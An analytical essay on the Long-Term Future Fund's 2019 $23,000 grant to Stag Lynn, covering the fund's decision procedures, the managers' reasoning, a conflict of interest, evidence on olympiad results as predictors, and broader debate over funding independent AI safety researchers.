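# Stag Lynn's 2019 Long-Term Future Fund grant and the case for funding independent researchers

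## The Long-Term Future Fund and how it chose grants in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and made grants to people and organisations working on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Its main concern was advanced AI. The fund grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It opened in 2017, and its managers announced in 2026 that they would close it, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

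In August 2019 the fund paid $23,000 to Stag Lynn, who planned to spend a year improving technical skills to be more useful to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Lynn had no fixed project. The fund published its reasons for the grant in unusual detail. Lynn would have had little chance of a grant sixteen months earlier, when the fund had only one manager and he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small projects.

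### From one manager to a committee

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement, set up the LTFF as one of four "EA Funds". CEA argued in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) that giving effectively is hard even for committed people, because donors who look beyond the standard recommended charities must first work out which cause matters most. The funds let them hand that work to a specialist. According to Giving What We Can's *Introducing EA Funds*, the LTFF's specialist was Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a much larger grantmaker.

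Private individuals supplied much of the money. In early 2017, EA Funds reported 403 donors across its four funds and $118,342 in donations to the LTFF (*Update on Effective Altruism Funds*). But a few large gifts could exceed all the others combined. Cryptocurrency donations added substantially to the fund in 2018, and a single donation of about $715,000 arrived in early 2019.

Under Beckstead, the fund gave out little of its money at first. Gaensbauer (2018) complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* that it had made one grant, of about $14,000, and still held more than $1 million. Beckstead had explained that April that he lacked the time to vet new projects of one or two people, that is, to find out whether the applicant and the plan were good enough to fund. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm a badly chosen project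 could do, for instance by representing an important idea poorly, or by failing but lingering and keeping a better project from taking its place.

When Beckstead did spend the balance that summer, all of it went to organisations he already knew. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists four payments from the LTFF, totalling $917,002. More than half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The rest went to CEA itself, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In a short explanation, Beckstead suggested that the recipients use the money to save staff time, for example by spending it on childcare or better electronics. He set the amounts roughly by headcount, with some extra for MIRI.

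In late 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a committee of five fund managers, who assessed applications and recommended grants: Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA argued that a team could put more effort into each grant, write fuller explanations and find applicants through more personal networks. The managers were unpaid and mostly had other full-time jobs.

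Their first round, in November 2018, was small and hurried. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports $95,500 in grants, of which $50,000 went to two established organisations and the rest to three new or small projects, including a summer school on AI safety. More than 50 small projects had applied, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000 in total.

### How the April 2019 round worked

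The committee's first large round came in spring 2019. Applications had been open for about a month when the unexpected $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened them for two more weeks, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). The fund received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 of them, for a total of $923,150, in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). CEA checked each recommended grant for legality, scope and large risks of harm, and its trustees made the final decision, according to a December 2019 overview by Sam Deere, who led EA Funds. CEA paid 21 of the 23 grants, worth $875,150, and private donors paid for the other two.

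Habryka described the voting in a comment under the Long-Term Future Fund's post. The managers put all applications into a shared spreadsheet with a column for each manager and adviser. Everyone read the applications mostly alone and scored them from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held a series of video calls, in which they debated at length every application that had at least one supporter and agreed who would contact references or speak to the applicant. Between calls, Habryka worked through deeper disagreements one to one, including how much the fund should give to individuals at all. People revised their scores as they went. Almost every grant the fund made ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

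Some of the managers were unhappy with this. Adding up scores favours an application that everybody finds vaguely good over one that somebody finds exciting, which is awkward for a fund that wanted to take risks. If applications needed a total above 3, one that got +1 from each of five managers would pass with 5, while one that got +5 from one manager and −1 from each of two others would fail with 3.

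In the second half of the month-long review, the fund managers tried budgets instead of scores. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the available money and how to spend 45% of it. A grant on a manager's 15% list went ahead largely at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed it. The committee then added up the proposals from the 45% lists until the money ran out. Habryka's brief account doesn't explain exactly how the two kinds of list fitted together, but the aim was fairly clearly to let individual managers decide much of the spending. If all five used their full 15%, they would commit three quarters of the budget on individual conviction, with the veto as the main check.

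The new method changed only two decisions, adding one grant that the scores would have excluded and dropping one that they would have funded. The managers accepted its results. The two methods probably agreed so closely because the managers had already spent weeks discussing the applications before they filled in the second spreadsheet.

Lack of time constrained the choice of grants more than the voting rule did. When a commenter asked why applications had failed, Habryka first said that some plans looked good but he did not have time to assess the people behind them. He thought this was probably why so many grantees were people the committee had dealt with before. A stranger's application took at least five extra hours of interviews, references and analysis, and often ten. He expected grants made without that work to do net harm on average. Still, he had never interacted directly with about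 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up. In such cases he relied instead on a referral from someone he trusted or a record of good judgement in public discussion. Other applications failed because he could not understand them, because the applicant had overlooked possible harms, or because the request was below the fund's $10,000 minimum. Habryka defended the minimum by citing CEA's cost of processing a grant, which he put at about $2,000 and later at about $1,000. Deere estimated it at $750.

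The fund still supported established organisations, giving a total of $250,000 to CFAR, MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that was trying to put alignment ideas into practice. But most of the other money went to individuals, in amounts between $10,000 and $70,000. Tegan McCaslin, for instance, received $30,000 to study AI forecasting and strategy as an independent researcher, someone who does research on a grant or savings without an employer or university directing the work. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to learn current machine-learning methods before starting a PhD. This was an upskilling grant, which covers living costs while the recipient learns, without the promise of a research result. Habryka felt less sure of it than of any other grant he recommended in the round, but was reassured that it was the smallest.

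*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an evaluation written two years later, calls the fund of this period "a different, more active beast" than Beckstead's. The evaluator also recalls that Forum readers scathingly criticized some of the new grants.

### The August 2019 round

Wage took over from Fallshaw as chair that summer, as CEA announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). The procedure stayed much the same. Managers entered a vote and a suggested amount for each application, and any of them could veto a grant. They had still not decided whether votes or budgets worked better.

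EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists thirteen grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | $75,080 | Research on AI policy while learning technical machine learning |
| Samuel Hilton, for HIPE | $60,000 | A staff member to help UK civil servants do more good |
| AI Safety Camp | $41,000 | Research programme for newcomers to AI safety |
| Sören M. | $36,982 | Extra income during a PhD on AI strategy |
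| Chris Chambers | $36,635 | Promoting a journal format that counters publication bias |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $30,000 | Independent, mathematical AI safety research |
| David Manheim | $30,000 | Modelling how states and companies affect existential risk |
| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | A year of building technical skills for AI safety |
| Lynette Bye | $23,000 | Productivity coaching for people in EA |
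| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | Research on complex systems |
| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | $20,000 | Fiction about existential risk |
| Roam Research | $10,000 | Note-taking software |
| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | Learning machine learning for AI safety research |

The grants total $415,697, of which Lynn's makes up about 5.5%. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave the total as $439,197 when it announced the round on the EA Forum. That figure must be a mistake, since the amounts listed beneath it add up to $409,197 (they include $13,500 for Dixon-Luinenburg, not $20,000). The figures on the fund's own page do add up.

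The August round was modest by the platform's standards. Together with the April round and a November round of $466,000 (EA Funds, 2019), the LTFF paid out about $1.76 million that year. This was about 18% of the $9.8 million that CEA's *2019 Annual Review* gives for all four funds. None of the August money went to the big organisations Beckstead had supported. The managers recommended $150,000 for CFAR, but the LTFF did not pay it.

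Five of the thirteen grants paid individuals for research or study they directed themselves. These grants, to Lynn, Gietelink Oldenziel, Siegenfeld, Skalse and Manheim, total $113,000, about 27% of the money granted in the round. The fund did not use this category, and the grants could be grouped differently. Siegenfeld and Skalse were still students, at MIT and Oxford, so "independent" describes their funded work better than their status. Counting Whittlestone's grant, which was part research and part study, would raise the share to about 45%.

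Even within this group, Lynn's plan was unusually open. Gietelink Oldenziel had a research direction and an internship at MIRI, whose researchers would keep giving him feedback. Siegenfeld meant to publish a paper that MIRI would evaluate. Skalse had already co-written a paper that Habryka ranked as probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment from the past year. Manheim's grant is the closest parallel, because the managers also backed him more than his plan. Habryka was not excited about Manheim's proposed project, but he trusted Manheim's sense of what to work on and told him to feel free to pursue whatever he thought best. But Manheim had a doctorate and a long public record to support that trust.

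Zhu wrote the case for three of the five, including Lynn. When asked on the Forum why so few independent grantees had a visible record online, Habryka replied that the fund received few applications from active online contributors, and that some grantees had come to the fund through Zhu's networking among people interested in alignment.

Deere warned donors to expect uneven results. The funds practised what people in EA call hits-based giving: backing many projects that will probably achieve little because a few large successes may justify funding them all. In the discussion below that overview, Habryka called many of the LTFF's grants to individuals high-risk bets, but he meant the risk that managers could steer money to their friends, rather than the risk that projects would achieve little. Outsiders found these grants hard to judge, and the managers often knew the recipients personally.

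How much a grant achieved depends on what would have happened without it. If the recipient would have done the same work anyway, using savings or another funder's money, the grant achieved little, however good the work was. Habryka considered this question in the case of Dixon-Luinenburg, who had written 1.2 million words of fiction in two years without such a grant. Habryka thought full-time work would be better than spare-time work, especially for duller tasks such as editing. He also thought funders should not refuse to pay people just because they would work for nothing, since the prospect of reward encourages others to try similar things. The second argument is a weaker defence of any single grant, because the benefit goes to people who have not yet applied.

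The managers had doubts about the round as a whole. Habryka said he was very excited about the grants but estimated "very roughly" that they were 25% less cost-effective than April's. He explained that he could choose only among the people who applied, and that he often recommended a project because it met a moderate standard of quality and was one of the few available of a kind he thought important.

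A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement then asked how good the best rejected application had been. Habryka first mentioned three that he would have liked to fund and that he rated above many of the grants the committee made. Excluding those, he guessed that the next grant in line would have been worth at least 90% as much per dollar as the weakest grant the fund made, and about 60% as much as the average one. Together, his guesses imply that an extra dollar in August bought a little under half of what an average dollar had bought in April. Habryka had helped pick the grants, and he made these quick estimates before any results were in. The estimates also don't show where Lynn's grant ranked within the round, because the managers published their reasons for individual grants but not their scores.

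## What the fund managers wrote about the grant to Stag Lynn

Alex Zhu recommended the grant and explained it briefly in EA Funds' August report. He wrote that Lynn intended to spend the year improving skills in areas such as programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, in order to contribute to AI safety research. Lynn also wanted to meet people working on existential risk and to help where possible, for instance at SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes that introduce gifted secondary-school students to ideas from EA and AI safety.

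Zhu mentioned two projects that Lynn might take up. One was to help bring certificates of impact into use. A certificate of impact is a tradeable claim to the credit for a piece of charitable work. Someone who has written a useful safety paper could issue a certificate for it, and a funder who values the paper could buy the certificate afterwards. Lynn hoped that certificates would help funders with different values coordinate and make it clearer who had contributed to a successful project. The other was to work as an unpaid personal assistant to someone in EA who was busy enough to need the help and productive enough to make it worthwhile. Neither project was AI safety research, though either might have supported it indirectly.

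### Zhu's argument

Zhu described Lynn as "smart, productive, and altruistic" and said Lynn had a record of useful work. He also thought Lynn would do more to reduce existential risk by building skills and joining the EA community full-time than by finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a job.

Lynn had shown his ability by placing highly in Latvian and European olympiads, including winning a gold medal in Latvia's 2015 mathematical olympiad. The evidence of his altruism and initiative was weaker. He and two others had tried to start a Latvian chapter of EA, but had only produced a website in Latvian. He had also volunteered for major responsibilities at ESPR camps, but these camps were still in the future.

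Zhu gave no evidence for the comparison with a degree or a job. He didn't mention how far Lynn had got with the degree, or what Lynn would do if the fund rejected the application. The case for the grant depends heavily on this comparison, because if Lynn would have learned the same things at university, the fund bought little with its $23,000, however talented Lynn was. A defender could reply that few universities taught AI safety in 2019 and that a self-directed student could choose better teachers and topics. Zhu may have had something like this in mind, since he put as much weight on joining the community as on studying.

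Zhu conceded that he was "not yet clear" on which projects Lynn would pursue, but still thought a very valuable result was likely. He reasoned that certificates of impact need a lot of work from someone who has technical skill and can get things done, and that Lynn seemed to have both qualities. This is a reason to think that Lynn could do the project, but not that Lynn would choose it or that funders would use the certificates. Zhu also claimed more than he needed to, since a fund that practises hits-based giving can justify a grant by a small chance of a large success. The claim that success is likely is much harder to defend when nobody has settled on a project.

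Zhu named no deliverable, no date for a progress report and nobody who would judge the year's work. Of the six people whose AI safety plans he wrote up in the April and August rounds, only Lynn had no arrangement for anyone to check the work. In April, Zhu had recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo to do independent AI safety research, and according to EA Funds, researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work. MIRI would also give feedback to Gietelink Oldenziel and evaluate Siegenfeld's paper, which would serve as similar checks on two of Zhu's August grants.

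MIRI's researchers could hardly have assessed a year of general study the way they could judge a paper, but the fund managers knew of less demanding checks. Helen Toner wrote that she would hope for a fuller evaluation of HIPE, the group supporting UK civil servants, before the fund renewed its grant. Habryka liked that Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg had asked for only three months of exploratory writing, because she could change course if it went badly. Lynn's grant covered a full year, and Zhu did not discuss splitting it into shorter periods.

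The evidence for Joar Skalse was also different. Like Lynn, he wanted money to learn, but he had co-written the paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue goals of its own. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement that he had kept using the paper's terminology for months and had seen several researchers he respected refer to it favourably. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but donors who doubted his judgement could read the paper themselves. They had much less to go on if they doubted Zhu's judgement of Lynn, whose grant was more than twice as large.

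### Olympiad results as a predictor

Habryka added to Zhu's writeup that he had met Lynn before and had broadly positive impressions, particularly of Lynn's "capacity for independent strategic thinking". He also gave the most concrete evidence of past work, writing that Lynn had helped SPARC and ESPR find and select strong participants and had suggested curriculum changes that gave students more chances to think for themselves.

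Habryka then wrote that success in mathematical olympiads is "one of the best predictors we have" of whether someone will make intellectual progress on the core problems of AI safety. He referred readers to his reasoning in an April recommendation on Mikhail Yagudin's request for $28,000 to give olympiad medalists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific thinking. A private donor eventually paid for the books. In the April report, Habryka argued that mathematical olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The students he had met at SPARC events had also struck him as altruistic and ambitious. When a reader asked why he favoured mathematics over engineering, he answered that mathematical skill was a better sign of general intelligence and more relevant to the technical problems of alignment.

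These were impressions, but there are data on what olympiad contestants go on to do. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. IMO contestants, all of school age, attempt six problems for up to 42 points. The study matched contestants' scores to databases of mathematics PhDs, publications and citations, and to lists of people who had won a Fields Medal or spoken at the field's main congress.

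Even within this very select group, contestants with higher scores tended to be more successful later. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Scores typically differed from the average by about 11 points, which corresponds to a difference of about 11 percentage points in the chance of a PhD. That is substantial, given that 22% of all contestants earned one. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

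In the best-known result, a gold medalist who went on to a mathematics PhD was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten mathematics department. That ratio is based on very few people. Roughly nine of the contestants, about 0.2%, won a Fields Medal.

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the work to five school olympiads and 126 scientific prizes. About one in 56 IMO gold medalists had won a major prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. But the advantage was mostly in mathematics. IMO contestants had won nearly 13% of the mathematics prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023, and only 11 prizes in all the other sciences. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether success in competitions helps cause later success or merely reveals talent.

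Some recent evidence seems to point the other way. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed research on leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. The research covered more than 34,000 top performers, according to Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*

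The two findings are compatible. Olympiad contestants won about 5% of the prizes that Agarwal and colleagues counted. Medalists are so rare that they can have far better odds of winning than anyone else and still make up a small minority of the winners. A funder can therefore reasonably count a medal in an applicant's favour, but would miss most of the best people by requiring one.

It is unclear how far this supports Habryka's claim about Lynn, partly because the level of competition may differ. Zhu and Habryka cited Latvian and European contests and did not mention the IMO. National olympiads also seem to identify future researchers. Lyu (2025) found in *Hard Problems* that nearly half of award winners at the US national olympiad earned a PhD in mathematics or a related field. But the United States has well over a hundred times as many people as Latvia, so an award there probably reflects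 stiffer competition.

A larger difficulty is that research differs from solving olympiad problems. As Agarwal and Gaule pointed out, an olympiad problem has a known solution, and contestants must find it in a short time without books or colleagues. Researchers also have to form concepts and decide what to ask, which olympiads test only indirectly. When discussing Skalse, Habryka guessed that clarifying confused concepts was the most important type of alignment research.

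Medals also don't show what people want to do with their talent. An IMO medalist made this objection in a forum comment, *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure*, seeing no sign that medalists were unusually altruistic or determined and reporting that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". Zhu had separate evidence on this point, since Lynn had given time to EA projects before asking for a grant.

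Habryka's claim is plausible for mathematical alignment research, which was much of what the fund supported in 2019. But none of these studies measured progress on AI safety. The claim also fit Lynn's plan poorly, because a medal indicates little about whether someone can get funders to adopt certificates of impact or be a good personal assistant. The studies can't support Zhu's preference for a funded year over a degree either. They count PhDs and academic prizes, so most of the successes they record belong to people who stayed at university. Agarwal and Gaule did recommend fellowships for talented young people, but for studying mathematics at university.

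### The conflict of interest

Zhu disclosed that Lynn was living with him when the fund made the grant and had been helping him with odd jobs. The arrangement lasted about six weeks, and Zhu described it as part of Lynn's plan to meet people in EA and be useful to them. He included Habryka's comments to compensate for the possible bias.

A reader of the announcement then asked how the managers dealt with conflicts of interest. Habryka described an informal procedure in the thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, wrote a note beside the application in the shared spreadsheet. The other managers decided whether that person should withdraw from voting, and so far they had always agreed with the person's own view on whether to do so. Habryka relied on the veto as a safeguard, and was confident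 that the fund would not make a grant if one manager thought another had a strong conflict and there was no independent evidence for the applicant.

The managers had no firm definition of a conflict of interest, but they treated some ties more seriously than others. Habryka expected managers only to note long friendships and disclose them publicly. If a manager shared a home with an applicant, the others hesitated to rely on that manager's word and usually looked for another opinion. Habryka expected managers to withdraw from voting on a current or former romantic partner's application, though he did not think this had ever come up.

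Habryka gave Lynn's grant as an example of this procedure. He also explained that the fund publicly disclosed a manager's conflict of interest when that manager's vote had affected the decision. If the managers followed that rule here, Zhu voted on his housemate's application and his vote affected the decision.

Habryka's second opinion reduced the problem but did not remove it. He had not shared a house with Lynn, and he contributed evidence that Zhu had left out, but he also knew Lynn personally and moved in the same circles. He had taken part in SPARC events, and CFAR, which had helped to run SPARC, was technically his employer at the time of the April round. The managers published no reference for Lynn from outside the committee, whereas Zhu cited a recommendation for Siegenfeld from a MIRI researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

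Siegenfeld and Zhu had been friends since they were undergraduates. Zhu was also a friend and former housemate of Conor White-Sullivan, who ran the note-taking company Roam Research. In all, Zhu disclosed a personal tie in three of his four writeups that round, the exception being Gietelink Oldenziel's. Those three grants totaled $53,000, out of $83,000 for all four.

The pattern doesn't prove favouritism. The managers were short of time, which already favoured people they knew, and Zhu probably learned more about how Lynn worked from six weeks in the same house than he would have from an interview. But that closeness also gave him a reason to be generous, and donors had no way to tell how much his judgement rested on what he had learned and how much on generosity.

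One reader told Habryka that the explanation had helped them decide how far to trust the fund, and that it belonged in the announcement. Habryka replied that he had felt odd about emphasising such an informal procedure. CEA was then drafting a stricter policy, but it mainly concerned grants to managers' own organisations and would not have covered housemates. Donors raised conflicts of interest again in a survey the following year, and EA Funds began developing its own policy, according to *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020).

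### Grantees without an online record

The commenter who asked why so few independent grantees had a visible record online knew of only two exceptions from the April and August rounds: Manheim and Alex Turner, a PhD student whom the fund had supported in April. The commenter would have looked first to people who wrote well about AI safety on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, and named five: John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger. The commenter suggested that such people might not be applying, or that the less visible applicants might be better or have stronger credentials. The commenter also thought the managers may have found it easier to get to know people offline, or may not have followed online discussion closely.

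Habryka said that few active online contributors applied, though he was usually excited when one did. He also said that there might be some disagreement about which online contributions were a sign of competence, and acknowledged that Zhu's networking "tends to select on some slightly different things".

One of the five then replied that they had applied unsuccessfully in the previous round. They said they had put little effort into the application, did not much need the money, and had not yet posted anything publicly. But they also had no references, because they knew few people in the field, and they suspected that people who write online are somewhat more isolated than other researchers. If so, Habryka's explanation is incomplete, because networking brings in applicants who already have someone to vouch for them, and a busy committee can assess those applicants more quickly.

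The same person was sceptical of paying people to do research that nobody else could read, unless they had already produced good work. Alignment researchers could build on each other's ideas only if they wrote them down.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, defended the fund's choices. He wrote that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the more technical Alignment Forum. He thought that the people one met at private research retreats or on visits to institutes such as MIRI were better on average than people who posted online. He also expected Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, to be biased in favour of its users if anything. Kulveit gave no data, and his comparison favoured the people he met in private, since somebody had usually judged them worth inviting. The original commenter replied that outsiders could not easily join those private discussions, because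 they lacked invitations or could not justify the cost of travel.

Habryka applied different standards to different applicants. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended Manheim's grant without Manheim's record of public discussion. Neither he nor Zhu cited any public writing by Lynn, and Habryka based his support for Lynn's grant on olympiad results, work at the summer programmes and personal acquaintance.

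The next round gave some support to his claim that online contributors only needed to apply. In November, Habryka (2019) recommended a $30,000 grant for Wentworth, one of the five people the commenter had named, to develop a theory of abstraction. One of his main reasons was that Wentworth had posted ideas on the Alignment Forum and received substantial responses from leading researchers. But Wentworth had also attended a MIRI summer programme and had strong testimonials from alignment researchers, so he was not known only through his writing.

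Donors could ask such questions only because the managers published so much. But the published reasons were one-sided by design, since the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Readers can therefore learn from Zhu's account of Lynn what persuaded him, but not whether Toner or Wage had objections, or what he knew from living with Lynn and chose to leave out. He also wrote it before the year's work could produce any results.

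Later grants are harder to examine because the fund made public reports optional for grantees in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). For the period from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) reported that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants.

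## Arguments for and against paying independent alignment researchers

Zhu's case for Lynn depended on the undefended assumption that a fund can do good by paying someone directly, with no university or employer in between. Donors and researchers had already argued about this in April 2019, when the fund's 23 recommendations drew more than 180 comments.

### Reaching people whom other funders miss

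One argument for small grants is that nobody else makes them. A $20,000 application can take a funder nearly as much work as a $1 million one, so large funders tend to make large grants. In 2022 the median AI safety grant was about $239,000 at Open Philanthropy and about $19,000 at the LTFF. Universities and companies mostly pay people they have admitted or hired. If some of the people left without funding would do valuable work, a small fund can support them without competing with other funders.

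A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's April announcement estimated that 20 of the 23 recommendations went to recipients whom individual donors and large funders would have missed. The count fell to 16 when they excluded four grants that other readers had questioned.

Both counts are probably too high. The commenter counted every recipient except CFAR, MIRI and Ought, without checking whether anyone else would have paid. The managers mentioned other funders when explaining several of these grants. CEA's separate EA Grants programme had considered supporting AI Safety Camp. The EA Meta Fund shared the cost of a postdoctoral position at Harvard. One forecasting project already had other backers and applied to the LTFF only because of logistical problems with them.

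Private donors also paid for two of the 20 grants, including the $28,000 one for olympiad medalists' books. EA Funds paid out $48,000 less than the managers had recommended, so the other must have been for $20,000. The only two grants of that size were for people without a fixed project. So at least one donor was willing to fund such a person, though perhaps only because the managers had already recommended the grant.

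The argument is more convincing for the independent alignment researchers in the grant round, since the managers mentioned no other funder for most of them. But that is weak evidence, because the managers may not have asked about other funding.

### Time to find the right place

Habryka gave a different argument for funding Tegan McCaslin. McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and proposed questions such as how much computation evolution had used to produce intelligence. Habryka liked the little of her work he had read, but said this was not why he recommended the grant.

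He gave two reasons. McCaslin had been part of the existential-risk community for several years, and he thought helping a trusted person find a better position took fewer resources than starting with an outsider, who might need years to learn how the community worked and earn its trust. He also pointed out that low salaries left people with few savings, so when a job didn't work out, they had to look for quick income instead of learning from what went wrong and trying other jobs. The grant would give McCaslin time to do both.

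This argument justifies temporary funding between jobs, which is how Habryka treated McCaslin's grant. He intended to examine her research much more closely if she applied again after six months to continue working alone. The argument also favours insiders by design. It fits Lynn less well, because he had not held a research job and was still earning the trust that McCaslin already had.

The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, was a cheaper way to fund someone's time than a grant like Lynn's. It housed people working on EA projects for about $7,500 per person per year, so Lynn's grant would have paid for three years there. One commenter suggested that a shared safety net like this could free up donations, since many people save for emergencies that never come, but also saw a risk that people would take advantage of it. Habryka was inclined to support the hotel because people take more risks when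 they know they won't run out of money. But he worried that it would attract young, dedicated people looking for guidance, who would be easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them.

### Work outside AI companies

AI companies employ many technical safety researchers. Employees and people hoping to work at these companies may hesitate to criticise them. Researchers funded by other sources can disagree more freely.

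The LTFF used this argument in a public appeal for funding in late 2024. It estimated that $1 million would buy roughly 10 person-years of work, at about $100,000 each. Divided evenly, the money might support five to ten people training or changing careers, and two to five established independent researchers. The fund conceded that its grants fell far short of balancing the companies' influence.

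A researcher whose grant ends in a year may need a job at one of those companies next, and so has much the same reason to avoid criticizing them. Independent researchers also depend on their funders, and the LTFF got a large share of its money from Open Philanthropy. Longer grants from several sources would protect a researcher's independence better than a one-year grant from a single fund.

### How likely success has to be

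Even a fund that practises hits-based giving needs the chance of success to be high enough. Suppose that a success is worth $1 million. This number is invented, as are all the values and probabilities in the rest of this calculation. Lynn's $23,000 grant would then break even if it raised the chance of success by 2.3 percentage points:

$23,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 2.3%

The grant should be judged by how much it increases Lynn's chance of success. If that chance were 5% without the grant and 6% with it, the grant would fall short.

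A fuller calculation includes the value of whatever the grantee gives up, such as useful work in a job, and the harm the grant might do. Habryka worried about harm when he recommended the April grant to Alex Turner. He doubted Turner's research direction, and would have feared drawing attention away from better approaches if other researchers had not spoken up for it. If *C* is the cost of the grant, *A* the value of the lost alternative, *H* the expected harm and *V* the value of a success, the grant has to raise the chance of success by at least:

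(*C* + *A* + *H*) ÷ *V*

Suppose that Lynn would otherwise have done work worth $30,000, and that the grant carries a 1% chance of causing $500,000 of harm, an expected harm of $5,000. The required increase is now $58,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 5.8 points. If giving the $23,000 to someone else could also have produced $2 of value per dollar, the required increase rises to 8.1 points.

But this depends on the value of a success, which nobody has measured. The 5.8 points become 0.58 if a success is worth $10 million, and 29 if it is worth $200,000. A supporter and a critic could agree about Lynn's abilities and still disagree about the grant because they value a good alignment researcher differently.

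A fund can't easily tell from the results whether grants to independent researchers are worth making. The LTFF made five grants for self-directed research or study in August 2019. If each had a 5.8% chance of success, there was a 74% chance that all five would fail, so the fund would learn little from five failures about whether the grants had been good decisions.

The possibility of rare, very large successes also does not automatically favour grants to individuals. In his April discussion of MIRI, Habryka argued that a few people and projects probably account for much of the total impact. He also thought that the qualities that make a project valuable, such as its staff and its choice of problem, tend to last. This suggests giving much more money to the best projects already known. But funders may not be able to identify the best projects in advance and can learn by trying many, which is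 a reason to spread money more widely. Habryka found both arguments plausible and said he was confused about how much MIRI should get.

### Grants to people without a project

Critics of the April round objected most directly to the two $20,000 grants for people without a fixed project. One was for Connor Flexman, who planned to do independent research with John Salvatier on how experts pass on skills to people in other fields. A critic called the description vague and wanted a much more concrete plan before the fund paid anything.

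Habryka had reservations too. He lived in the same group house as Flexman, and had seen no evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. But Salvatier, whose work he admired, recommended Flexman strongly. When a reader asked for more detail, Habryka mentioned Flexman's research experience, good results in forecasting tournaments and success running a small hedge fund.

Salvatier had originally asked for money to hire Flexman, which would have given Flexman a defined job and someone to answer to. Habryka chose to pay Flexman directly, so that Flexman could move to another project if this one went badly. That choice makes sense if Habryka trusted Flexman to notice when an idea was failing, but he lacked independent evidence that Flexman could do this.

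The other grant was for a former CFAR instructor who wanted a year to think and test new projects. One commenter was willing to back promising newcomers who were trying something new, but expected clearer results from someone who had worked in the field for two years. They also suspected that organisations had a lower bar for paying members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. By the commenter's standard for newcomers, Lynn's lack of a research record would be excusable, though it would still leave donors with little to judge him by.

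Defenders of open-ended grants reply that a detailed plan is of little use in a field that doesn't yet understand its problem. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay about why donors struggled to fund the field, argued that nobody knew which skills were crucial, what a textbook should contain or how to divide the problem into parts. Another commenter concluded that many people should explore different directions at once. They could start without waiting for a supervisor or a standard course, either of which might push everyone towards the same ideas.

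The commenter who had described the field's confusion agreed that this could work on a small scale, but feared that a lot of money would lead people to work on whatever impressed funders. The advocate of parallel exploration thought scarcity could cause the same problem, because every rejection encourages applicants to copy the projects funders seem to like.

Parallel exploration is a good reason to fund people with unusual research ideas. It is a weaker reason for Lynn's grant, because Lynn mainly planned to study subjects such as programming and game theory. These already have textbooks and teachers, even if nobody knew which would be most useful for alignment.

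### Weak feedback and short grants

Independent researchers may have nobody nearby to notice a mistake or suggest a better question. *How to turn money into AI safety?* favours research inside organisations for this reason, and because many projects need several people's skills. Organisations can also provide equipment and administrative help.

The LTFF did not fill this gap. When a reader asked in April how the managers would follow up on their grants, Habryka said they lacked the time to do it properly. For the time being, he expected to look closely at past work only when someone applied for more money. A grantee who had a bad year and left the field would have little reason to apply again, so the managers would learn least about some of their worst grants.

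Short grants leave researchers insecure even when the work goes well. A newcomer may need a year of study before they can do useful work, and by then a one-year grant has run out. They must then apply again, look for one of the few jobs in the field, or return to a career that has suffered from the gap. People with children or established careers often can't take that risk. Paying independent researchers therefore selects for people who can tolerate insecurity, which has little to do with research ability.

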